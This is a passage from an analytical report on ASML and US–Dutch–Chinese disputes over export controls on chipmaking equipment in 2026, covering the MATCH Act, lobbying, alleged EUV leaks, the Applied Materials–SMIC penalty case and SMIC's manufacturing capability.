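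The gap between them narrows if "major competition" means a company that could take ASML's customers in Taiwan or South Korea. A Chinese machine could be too slow and imprecise for TSMC and still good enough for a 28 nm fab in Shanghai that has no alternative. Fouquet's answer applies much better to a rival for TSMC's business than to one that supplies the Shanghai fab. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese industry figure who expects domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. His position in the industry gives him reason to be optimistic, and he doesn't specify which machines he means.

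### What ASML told different audiences

ASML has mostly told investors that it can cope with the controls. In a December 2024 press release, it said the new American rules would not change its long-term scenarios, because it bases them on worldwide demand for wafers, wherever chipmakers produce them. By this reasoning, if Chinese fabs make fewer chips, others will make more and buy the machines to do so. This reassures shareholders, but it undermines the argument that a ban would seriously damage ASML.

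Governments and the press have heard much more about the damage. Meyer reports that ASML was not at the January 2023 negotiations, although Wennink saw its role as "making sure people understand how this industry works". Bakolia (2026) reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that Fouquet warned the Trump administration in September 2026 that going too far could create the strong competitor that export controls are meant to prevent, and that he repeated the warning in November. ASML also had to deny in June that it had shipped an EUV machine to China.

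Another argument appeared in late November 2026, in an interview with Fouquet reported by HardverFokusz.hu. He accepted that restrictions on the most advanced technology are essential to protect know-how, but argued that controlled deliveries of other machines make it easier to assess and steer China's development. This might appeal to Western officials, because it presents each sale as a source of information and influence, but it gives Chinese customers little reason to buy.

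These messages could all be true. A ban could cost ASML several billion euros in the short run, leave its 2030 sales largely unchanged, and still encourage a rival that becomes important after 2030. But ASML rarely presents all three together, and each audience mostly hears the one that makes selling to China look sensible. ASML also says little publicly about SMIC's use of immersion machines to make AI processors, which is the main reason for the bill.

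### The other toolmakers

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, publish China's share of their total revenue. Their annual reports show much the same surge as ASML's. Their fiscal years end at different times, so a column covers different months for each company.

| Company | Year ends in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | October | 27% | 37% | 30% |
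| Lam Research | June | 26% | 42% | 34% |
| KLA | June | 27% | 43% | 33% |
| Tokyo Electron | March | About 25% | About 44% | About 42% |
| ASML | December | 26% | 36% | About 29% |

Tokyo Electron's 2025 figure looks high partly because its year began in April 2024, when Chinese buying was near its peak.

The American companies have been more willing to estimate the cost of particular rules. KLA estimated that the December 2024 restrictions would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $500 million. In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million in its next fiscal year, and Lam Research gave a similar figure for 2026. BIS suspended the rule the following month. Outsiders can check such estimates more easily than a percentage, but companies have an interest in making a rule look expensive while officials are deciding whether to keep it.

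Like ASML, the four companies attributed most of the surge to mature chips. Applied Materials also pointed to large deliveries to Chinese DRAM makers, which it expected to decline. Lam Research predicted that China's share of its revenue would drop below 30 per cent in 2026.

### Whether demand changed or only the description

ASML's critics could argue that its descriptions of Chinese demand change with the politics. In 2023 it said that Chinese fabs were catching up on old orders for mature chips, which made the surge look harmless. In 2025 it told investors worried about China that sales would soon return to normal. In October 2026, when Congress was considering a ban partly because of stockpiling, it called the demand intrinsic, implying that customers were buying what they needed.

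ASML has described similar sales to China in very different ways. It expects China to spend about €8.9 billion in 2026, only about 5 per cent less than in 2025. Fouquet had called the 2024 and 2025 level abnormal, but a year later Dassen attributed almost the same amount to underlying needs.

ASML's view of what is normal is defensible. It seems to judge this by China's share of its sales, which fell from about 29 per cent to about 20. Customers elsewhere were also buying far more, and higher memory prices gave Chinese DRAM makers a good reason to expand. A Chinese chipmaker's €1 billion order for machines may have been ahead of need in 2025 but could be a sensible response to the market in 2026.

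Five toolmakers in three countries, selling different equipment under different rules, all reported the surge at about the same time, which shows that it was real. Their reports can't show why customers bought, because customers place the same orders whether they fear a future ban or are expanding. IO+ says that CXMT and YMTC stockpiled machines, but according to GuruFocus, Dassen said in October 2025 that the expected fall was a normalisation and not a sign of stockpiling.

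ASML's warning that controls would create Chinese rivals has hardly changed since Wennink's remarks in 2021. Those came before the American rules of October 2022 and five years before the MATCH Act, so the company didn't invent the argument for the bill. Its explanations for Chinese demand have varied much more, and the forecasts based on them have been too low two years running. The simplest reading is that Chinese demand did change, and that ASML chose whichever of several roughly true descriptions suited the moment.

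If Chinese fabs have built up a large stockpile, their orders should eventually drop sharply, but by October 2026 there had been no such drop over a full year. Sales to China doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, after the MATCH Act was introduced in April. Machines take three to six months to deliver, so the timing is consistent with fabs buying early to beat a ban. But China's share of sales also jumped between the same two quarters of 2025, when there was no bill, so the increase may only reflect uneven deliveries. If Congress passes the act and gives allies until the summer or autumn of 2027 to comply, Chinese fabs will have a strong reason to order every machine they can get before then, so high sales that year would be poor evidence of underlying demand.

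## What the Dutch, Japanese and Chinese governments want

ASML's interests overlap only partly with those of the Dutch government. The Dutch government accepts limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, as long as the Netherlands sets them. Japan has similar rules and has said much less about the MATCH Act. The Chinese government wants its fabs to keep foreign machines running until domestic ones can replace them. In April 2026 it gave itself new powers to punish companies that follow American orders.

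### What the Dutch government objects to

The Dutch government shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and considers national security decisive in export control, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, a set of answers to parliament dated 12 May. His main objection to the US bill is that it would let Washington decide Dutch export policy. He argued that each country is responsible for its own export laws, so the Netherlands opposes laws that reach into other countries. His secondary objections were economic. Broad measures could cut chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable.

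In further answers on 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that export policy under EU law is country-neutral and that officials judge each application on its merits. He contrasted this with the MATCH Act, which would have officials presume refusal for every buyer in China. In practice the two methods often give the same result, because the Dutch already block EUV machines and, almost certainly, the newer immersion machines. The difference matters mainly for the NXT:1980i and for servicing, where some Chinese customers still get approval.

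In June, shortly after Bloomberg reported American suspicions that EUV technology had reached China, a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the government agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure must not steer Dutch export controls. Sjoerdsma (2026) answered only "yes" on 10 July, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*.

### Why the Dutch tightened their rules anyway

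American pressure preceded the Dutch decisions of 2019, 2023 and 2024, but the Dutch government also had reasons of its own. Schreinemacher, then trade minister, explained them in a March 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2023). She wrote that Dutch export policy for chip technology aimed to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. She added that advances in the technology and talks with international partners pointed to a need for some additional controls.

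Schreinemacher preferred to change the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that the EU follows, but Russia could block this, so she also announced a national list. By September 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan had controlled goods that Wassenaar does not cover, although CSIS claims that neither can. The case-by-case principle is a more serious legal obstacle to matching the American bill. The EU does ban exports of such goods to one country, Russia, but through sanctions, which every member state has to approve.

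In 2024 the Dutch government also wanted to regain control over licensing. Since October 2023, American rules had covered some shipments of the NXT:1970i and 1980i that Dutch rules did not. Members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences in both countries, according to a Reuters report in tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. Because BIS defers to allies that have their own controls, the Dutch could regain control by copying the American rule, and their September 2024 order borrowed its wording on lithography. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* described the result as the same rules under a different regulator.

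Reinette Klever, the trade minister who signed the order, cited security, saying that advanced chips can have military uses. Techzine also points to the change of prime minister that summer. Mark Rutte had mostly tried to limit the loss of trade, while his successor, Dick Schoof, had run the domestic intelligence service and was much more suspicious of China. These explanations are hard to separate because the order is consistent with all of them.

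The MATCH Act would leave the Dutch less discretion than they had in 2024, when they could adopt American wording and still decide each application. If they adopted the bill's controls, Dutch officials would still issue the decisions but would have to start from a presumption of refusal. This helps to explain why the Dutch government has resisted more strongly this time, after giving way in 2023 and 2024.

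### The campaign against the bill

By August 2026 the Dutch were lobbying heavily in Washington with little prospect of success, according to a Dutch news report summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

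Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate" and "unacceptable" the next day. ANP's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* reports that his government was trying to detach it from the defence budget, because Congress was practically certain to pass the budget. Jetten also planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. According to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*, he argues that the United States benefits from a strong ASML and, like the company, warns that tighter limits would spur Chinese innovation.

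On 30 November EU trade ministers raised their objections with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, by video link. Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said at a press conference that European controls were working, that there had been no leaks, and that Greer was willing to keep talking (ABC Color, *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones*, 2026). But the bill's sponsors object mainly to machines that ASML sold lawfully, so even perfect enforcement of the current European rules would not satisfy them.

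Sjoerdsma said after the meeting that his colleagues agreed on the importance of a joint response but saw no need to describe it yet, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. A trade expert mentioned one possible response to Reuters, the EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws on its list. CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026) reports that the EU adopted the statute in 1996 against American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran and last revived it in 2018, again over Iran. Most large European companies still left Iran after 2018 because they had more to lose in the American market. ASML would face the same choice between obeying American law and obeying European law.

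Sefcovic also announced that the EU was preparing a tool to restrict access to its single market, with details due the following week, according to the Taiwanese report *關切美出口管制法案 歐盟促透過對等協商達共識* (聯合新聞網). He was discussing the use of trade and supply chains as weapons when he announced it, and could have meant China as easily as the United States.

The Dutch need Brussels partly because they are vulnerable to retaliation when they act alone. The EU has no equivalent of BIS, and export licensing is a national power, as the trade ministry told the Tweede Kamer (2022), so anyone who dislikes a Dutch decision can punish the Netherlands specifically. The Americans may also find negotiation difficult. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements and has sharply cut staff contacts with foreign governments. Even so, both versions of the bill give BIS officials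 only months to reach a deal.

On 4 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. Senator Scott had cleared the bill for the defence package the day before, so the attempt to separate the bill from the package probably came too late. The G20 meeting might also fall after the vote. Asking Trump not to enforce the law would be difficult if the House wording survived, because that version orders the Commerce Department to act when allies do not comply. An informal promise not to enforce it would give ASML little protection, since a later administration could still prosecute the company.

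### AI chips and the double standard

Europeans also ask why ASML should stop selling older machines to China while American companies sell AI chips there. The Trump administration has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case, in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. Sjoerdsma told parliament that permitting such sales while demanding tighter controls from allies "doesn't add up".

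The complaint is a fair criticism of the administration but less so of Congress. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bills moving alongside the MATCH Act include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Another bill would require exported AI chips to be trackable. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three, wants to stop sales of both the chips and the equipment that makes them. American supporters can also point out that their own toolmakers are not allowed to service advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML still is.

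The bill does not fully address the European argument, because it would apparently still let the administration license the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 to China, but it could reverse that decision. The stronger American reply is that a lithography machine helps make new processors for decades, whereas selling China a thousand processors adds only a thousand. A government worried about China's capacity in 2035 could therefore reasonably be stricter about machines, while one worried about the next two years would have more reason to block processor sales.

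### Japan's position

The Japanese government justified its 2023 controls in much the same terms as the Dutch. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then industry minister, said the controls would keep the equipment out of military use and fulfil Japan's responsibilities as a country that holds the technology. His ministry denied targeting any one country, according to InfoCom's *Chipsets* (2023).

Japan has at least as much at stake as the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on China than ASML does. Both it and Canon would lose sales and service work at the Chinese companies the bill singles out. Nikon would also lose its sales of immersion machines in China, including the NSR-S631E, which Tom's Hardware lists among the bill's targets.

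Yet Japanese ministers do not appear to have taken a public position on the bill, and Jetten did not name Japan among the governments working with him. Japan's dispute with Beijing may partly explain this. China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan. In September 2026 it began charging importers deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*.

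Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa protested that export rules "targeting only Japan" go against international practice. A Japanese rule that refused machines only to China would be open to the same complaint. Tokyo therefore has good reason to dislike the bill, but also to avoid a public quarrel with Washington while Beijing is putting pressure on Japan. CSIS thinks Trump's remarks about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to defend in Japan.

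### China's decrees, minerals and equipment quota

China formally objects that the United States has no right to regulate trade between China and third countries. In April its Commerce Ministry warned that the MATCH Act would seriously disrupt the international trading order and global chip supply, and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. That month the government also issued new rules that would let it take such measures.

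CSIS describes one set, the Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, as combining China's scattered export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework. Another decree deals with foreign laws that China considers unlawfully extraterritorial. According to Sjoerdsma, it allows countermeasures and provides for a list of foreign organisations and people who help to implement such laws. He notes that these countermeasures can also be extraterritorial, which gives Beijing a power much like the one it condemns. Zhang reports in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, that the authorities may freeze a company's assets, restrict its imports and exports, and fine it.

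Beijing can use critical minerals to hurt companies that have little business in China. It suspended the broad export controls it announced in October 2025 and confirmed that the suspension covered the EU, according to Ukrinform's *EU and China agree to continue negotiations on export controls*. Under the same truce, the United States has suspended its Affiliates Rule, but only until 10 January 2027. If Trump signs the MATCH Act in late December, China will have an opportunity to respond soon afterwards.

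The Dutch have already faced Chinese retaliation. CSIS reports that in 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of mature chips based in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure, and that China's response led to supply problems that shut Honda plants in Mexico. China has also remained open to talks. During a visit by the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, on 25 November, the two countries reaffirmed their regular talks on export controls in a declaration that did not mention the bill.

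China is reducing its need for foreign equipment. Since December 2025 it has required fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers, according to CSIS, though Samsung and SK Hynix have received one-year waivers to import DUV machines. Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of domestic needs, so most fabs probably have to fill the quota with other kinds of domestic equipment. The policy supports Moolenaar's warning that ASML's Chinese market is temporary. China wants to decide when its fabs stop buying from ASML, and an American ban would prevent that.

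### One service contract under three governments

Suppose that in 2025 ASML agreed to maintain ten NXT:1980i machines at a Chinese DRAM fab until the end of 2029, for €3 million per machine per year (invented terms). Suppose also that Trump signs the MATCH Act, in its House wording, on 20 December 2026, and the Dutch decline to adopt the same controls. From 17 August 2027 ASML would need American permission to continue the work, with about €71 million of the contract remaining. Little would change if BIS granted permission, but if it refused, ASML would have to break either American law or the contract.

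If ASML stops work, the fab can sue for damages. Export contracts usually excuse a supplier that the law prevents from delivering, but a Chinese court may not accept American law as an excuse when Chinese decrees penalise companies for obeying it. The authorities could also put ASML on their new list and fine it or restrict its trade. ASML might then also lose sales that the MATCH Act would still allow, such as dry machines for unlisted fabs.

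Continuing would be worse for ASML, which could face American penalties and lose access to American parts, including the Cymer light sources it needs for customers everywhere. It would almost certainly stop rather than risk €44 billion in annual sales to keep €30 million a year. ASML already warned of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities" in its 2025 annual report, as quoted by Zhang.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked Sjoerdsma about this problem twice. He replied in May and June but answered neither question directly, and he would not speculate about which European instrument might protect ASML. The Blocking Statute could make the problem worse by forbidding ASML to obey the American refusal.

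ASML's legal position might be better if the Dutch adopted the controls themselves. Its own government would then be restricting parts and engineers leaving the Netherlands, which Beijing would find harder to call extraterritorial. The company could still lose a lawsuit, and the Chinese supply-chain rules might still apply. But Beijing would direct more of its anger at the Dutch government, as it did over Nexperia, and that government would have given up the discretion it has spent 2026 defending.

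## Whether the controls have been kept

European ministers oppose the MATCH Act partly on the grounds that the existing controls work, and Sefcovic said in November 2026 that there had been no leaks. But in a series of meetings that spring, at least one of them in April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China, which would be a very serious leak. Bloomberg revealed the meetings on 19 June, in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned*.

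### The EUV allegation

Several senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, and other components that could go into one. They said the evidence was too sensitive to show, and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine in China. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

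ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Export law also uses the term "specially designed", which excludes many items, such as a general-purpose pump that happens to fit an EUV machine. Read literally, the statement doesn't cover lifting frames or transport crates either, because nobody uses those inside a machine. ASML may well have meant it broadly, since it was denying everything the officials alleged. But the two sides could also be describing the same shipments in different words.

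No public evidence has appeared since. By early July ASML had asked for proof several times and received none, according to Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, an article from The Economist. Some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". An internal Dutch foreign ministry note of 3 July, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the reports as "geruchten" (rumours).

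A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Dutch authorities had no reason to take enforcement action at that point. He would not say whether Washington had shared any information, so it is unclear whether Dutch officials had examined American evidence and found it weak, or had never seen any. In late November Bakolia could still cite only the June report and ASML's denial.

### How hard an EUV machine is to hide

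An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is the size of a school bus. It has 100,000 components and travels only by air, on several planes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) explains that some industry observers ridiculed the claim because the machine then needs extensive installation, calibration and service. A smuggler would also have to get the machine out of a fab whose owner had paid perhaps €240 million for it.

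After the April meeting, ASML circulated a document in Washington reporting 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. ASML wrote that it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers cannot move one without its help. The company has an obvious interest in making these claims, but they would be easy to disprove if false, since the serial number of a single machine in China would be enough.

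The 26 retired machines are the weakest point in ASML's account. If a working machine at TSMC disappeared, both TSMC and ASML would know at once. A retired one presumably sends no data and earns no money, so its disappearance would be easier to miss. ASML says it also knows exactly where the retired machines are. A Chinese fab that got hold of one would struggle to run it without ASML's engineers, parts and software, but Chinese engineers could learn a lot by taking it apart.

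Many industry experts consider it highly unlikely that a complete machine reached China, though some think components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. This seems a reasonable assessment. The US government has not announced any penalty based on the claim that a complete machine got there, which counts a little against it, because a smuggled EUV machine would be among the biggest known breaches of the controls. Officials would not tell Bloomberg why there had been no penalty. They may be protecting a source or the trade truce with Beijing.

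Washington could settle the claim most quickly by giving Dutch customs a serial number, a photograph or freight records. ASML has a harder task because it must show that the alleged shipments did not happen. An independent inspector could come close to showing this for complete machines by visiting the retired ones and checking the location of the others. Testing the claim about components would require comparing the alleged shipments with the export declarations of ASML and its suppliers.

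Chinese chips could also provide evidence. Very fine lines without the uneven gaps of multiple patterning would suggest that a fab had used EUV, but they wouldn't show who made the machine. A machine that stayed in a laboratory would leave no such trace.

### Applied Materials and SMIC

The best-documented breach involves American machines and has nothing to do with lithography. Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which bombard wafers with ions, at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) uses the company's internal documents to explain how it sent them to SMIC without licences:

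1. In spring 2020 the company's trade staff expected restrictions on SMIC and began planning to finish its machines in South Korea.
2. On 25 September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.
3. From March 2021 the Gloucester plant partly built machines to SMIC's orders and sent them to Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
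4. Workers in Korea finished and tested the equipment, and Applied Materials shipped it to China. Its export software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block if a machine met the criteria on an internal checklist.

The company shipped equipment for 54 implanters in this way by June 2022 and attempted two more shipments. The total value was about $126 million. During the same period, it was applying to BIS for licences to send such equipment to SMIC directly from Massachusetts.

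The checklist tested whether the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, which the company thought would make them foreign goods. The idea comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS reasoned that the machines were still American because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there. The 25 per cent allowance for US content applies only to foreign-made goods, so it did not apply. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law, but the company's internal emails clearly show that it set up the Korean route to keep SMIC as a customer.

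Applied Materials admitted the violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million. BIS says the penalty is twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, says it is the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed. BIS also says the staff and executives responsible no longer work at Applied Materials. The company must also carry out two audits of its exports to China. BIS suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports, but the ban could take effect if it fails to pay or to complete the audits.

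The fine was about 1 per cent of Applied Materials' 2022 revenue. The company had estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, so the fine alone might not deter another company in the same position. The threat of an export ban is much more serious for a manufacturer that earns about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad. But the settlement came more than three years after the last attempted shipment, and it does not require anyone to remove the machines from SMIC's fabs.

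If Applied Materials had really built the implanters in Korea, mostly from non-American parts, the shipments might have been legal at the time. The law firm Fenwick notes that BIS has since narrowed this gap by extending its direct product rules to some foreign-made equipment for SMIC.

### Sales that broke no rule

Applied Materials also continued to supply SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List. BIS mentions these sales in its order but did not charge the company over them. The Affiliates Rule would cover many such sales if BIS brought it back.

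Neighbouring fabs create a similar problem. Suppose a chipmaker has a 7 nm fab and a 28 nm fab on the same site. A toolmaker could lawfully supply the 28 nm fab, and the chipmaker could then carry wafers there from the 7 nm fab for some processing steps. The tool would never move, and the toolmaker might not know about the arrangement.

Some disputed sales go to companies on the list. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg accused ASML, without giving details, of providing technological support to SwaySure, a Huawei partner that BIS listed in 2024, to help it withstand US rules. Those rules still permit some overseas business with SwaySure, so the support may have been lawful. Hindustan Times notes that the US government could make ASML stop this work but has not done so.

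In 2025 Nieuwsuur, a Dutch television news programme, asked ASML about five shipments in 2024 to customers that the programme linked to China's defence industry. ASML replied that the shipments contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, and declined to discuss customers. It also argued that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should be under export controls, because national security is the responsibility of governments. Governments do make the rules, but ASML's engineers work inside Chinese fabs and may see things there that Dutch officials cannot.

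American officials also resent that ASML sped up shipments before the Dutch immersion controls took effect. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. No proven smuggling case involves anywhere near the roughly 90 immersion machines that Chinese buyers appear to have received in 2024 alone. Sales that governments allowed ASML to make therefore probably explain more of China's lithography capacity than smuggling does.

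### Second-hand machines and parts

The evidence on second-hand equipment comes mainly from a December 2025 Reuters investigation into a prototype EUV machine that a Chinese team built in Shenzhen. According to Modern Diplomacy's summary of the investigation, *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others on secondary markets and through intermediary companies. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Reuters saw auction listings for older ASML equipment in China as recently as October 2025.

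The Dutch licence requirement covers exports from the Netherlands, so it does not apply to an auction inside China. American rules do cover some transfers within China, but BIS would have trouble enforcing them against a Chinese seller and a Chinese buyer. Whether anyone broke the law by supplying the Nikon and Canon parts depends on when the parts left Japan, who sent them and what the sender knew about the buyer.

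Second-hand machines outside China are easier to control, though not necessarily for the Dutch. If a chipmaker in South Korea sold a used NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab, the machine would be exported from Korea, so the seller would have to consider Korean law and perhaps American law. ASML might hear of the sale only when the new owner asked for help installing the machine.

Buyers can also try to get parts and upgrades from other companies. The Dutch licence requirement does not cover standard components, or anything a supplier outside the EU makes and ships. This is probably why some experts find smuggled components more plausible than a smuggled machine. According to Tom's Hardware, nobody could build an EUV machine from spare or scrap parts. Even if that is right, such parts could help engineers test a Chinese design or repair an old machine.

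### Former ASML staff

*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a US court ruled in 2018 that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen ASML's secrets. The evidence about the Shenzhen prototype is weaker than that ruling, because it comes from people who spoke to Reuters about a secret project.

According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built the prototype by reverse-engineering the company's machines. TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* adds that the engineers worked under false names in a secure compound and that national security rules forbade them to tell outsiders about the work. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses for successful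 reconstructions.

One China watcher called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). This seems harsh if the engineers simply changed jobs, which is legal in itself. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, but that they have signed confidentiality agreements and it has won some cases over stolen trade secrets. An engineer who copies files leaves evidence that a court can examine, but it is much harder to prove that someone used what they remembered, especially inside a guarded compound in Shenzhen.

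### What BIS and Dutch customs can check

BIS built its case against Applied Materials from company emails, licence applications and shipping records. It has far less access to evidence in China, where its officers need the government's consent to visit a fab. The settlement's audits will cover Applied Materials' exports to China in 2026 and 2027, but they are internal, and the first report is not due until July 2027.

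Dutch officials do most of their checking before a machine leaves the country. For each licence application, they assess the goods, the buyer and the declared use, according to the trade minister's 2024 answers to parliament, posted on berthub.eu. If they suspect a violation, the customs service can investigate, and the public prosecutor takes over if customs finds a criminal offence. Sjoerdsma said in June that Dutch export rules were "perhaps the strictest in the entire world", but customs officers at Schiphol airport cannot see which production line a machine is used on after export.

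There seem to be no public figures for how many chip-equipment shipments BIS or Dutch customs inspects, or how many people they assign to the work, so it is hard to know how reliable Sefcovic's assurance about leaks is. If a fab moved an NXT:1980i to a 7 nm line, the ASML engineers who came to service it would probably be the first outsiders to notice. Dutch officials could require ASML, as a condition of its service licences, to report where each machine is and what it prints, though Chinese customers might then refuse to let the engineers in.

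## What Chinese fabs can make without EUV machines

Nobody has shown that a Chinese fab uses an EUV machine, and SMIC has made steadily denser chips without one. Its newest process roughly matches one that TSMC runs partly on EUV machines, though SMIC pays more for it and wastes more silicon. In 2026 SMIC also took over much of the work of making Huawei's AI processors. These processors need so few immersion machines that China's could certainly print them in the huge numbers that supporters of a wider ban expect, but other shortages, above all of memory, probably limit how many Huawei can sell.

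### SMIC's processes since 2022

SMIC has had three generations of 7 nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. It used N+1 for the chips of 2022. N+2 followed in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's N7 process. CSIS called the phone chip a legitimate breakthrough because American restrictions on SMIC and Huawei had aimed to stop them at 10 nm.

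TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and measures them, established in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that SMIC's N+3 process arrived in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. The fullest public measurements are in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), which Ahmad and Wagner wrote for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They compared cross-sections of a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV, under an electron microscope. SMIC's chip had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's.

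The finest wires in the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm, and their widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. Multiple patterning leaves this kind of unevenness, so the alternating widths are fairly good evidence that SMIC printed the chip's finest layers on immersion machines.

SMIC's N+3 process is significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell, according to TechInsights' measurements, though some accounts call it a 5 nm process. It is about 18 per cent less dense than TSMC's by Ahmad and Wagner's figures. Chips made on N+3 are also inefficient. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's N+3 Kirin chip while drawing 1 watt, against the Kirin core's 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this gap partly to Huawei's core designs, not only to SMIC's process.

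### Huawei's stock of TSMC dies

Until 2026, Huawei's AI processors were a poor guide to what SMIC could do. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI processor of 2025, contains two large dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and TSMC made many of these dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report.

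Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend processors shipped in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments needed at most about 2.2 million dies, so the stock of TSMC dies could have covered both years, even after some losses in packaging. SMIC also made Ascend dies in this period, and a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, credits it with making the 910 line. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C.

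The Ascend 950, which entered mass production in early 2026, is better evidence of what Chinese fabs can make. Epoch AI expects it to depend much more heavily on SMIC, which makes its two computing dies on N+3. Each die measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for a 910C die. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC could make more of them without defects. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will use it up in 2026.

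### Yield and cost

Published yield estimates for SMIC's advanced processes range from 20 to 40 per cent, but they concern different processes and perhaps different dies. The American Enterprise Institute took the 20 per cent figure from a March 2025 item on the news site TechPowerUp about a 5 nm process that SMIC had not yet finished. Hindustan Times attributes the 40 per cent figure to industry insiders and compares it with a usual yield of 80 per cent.

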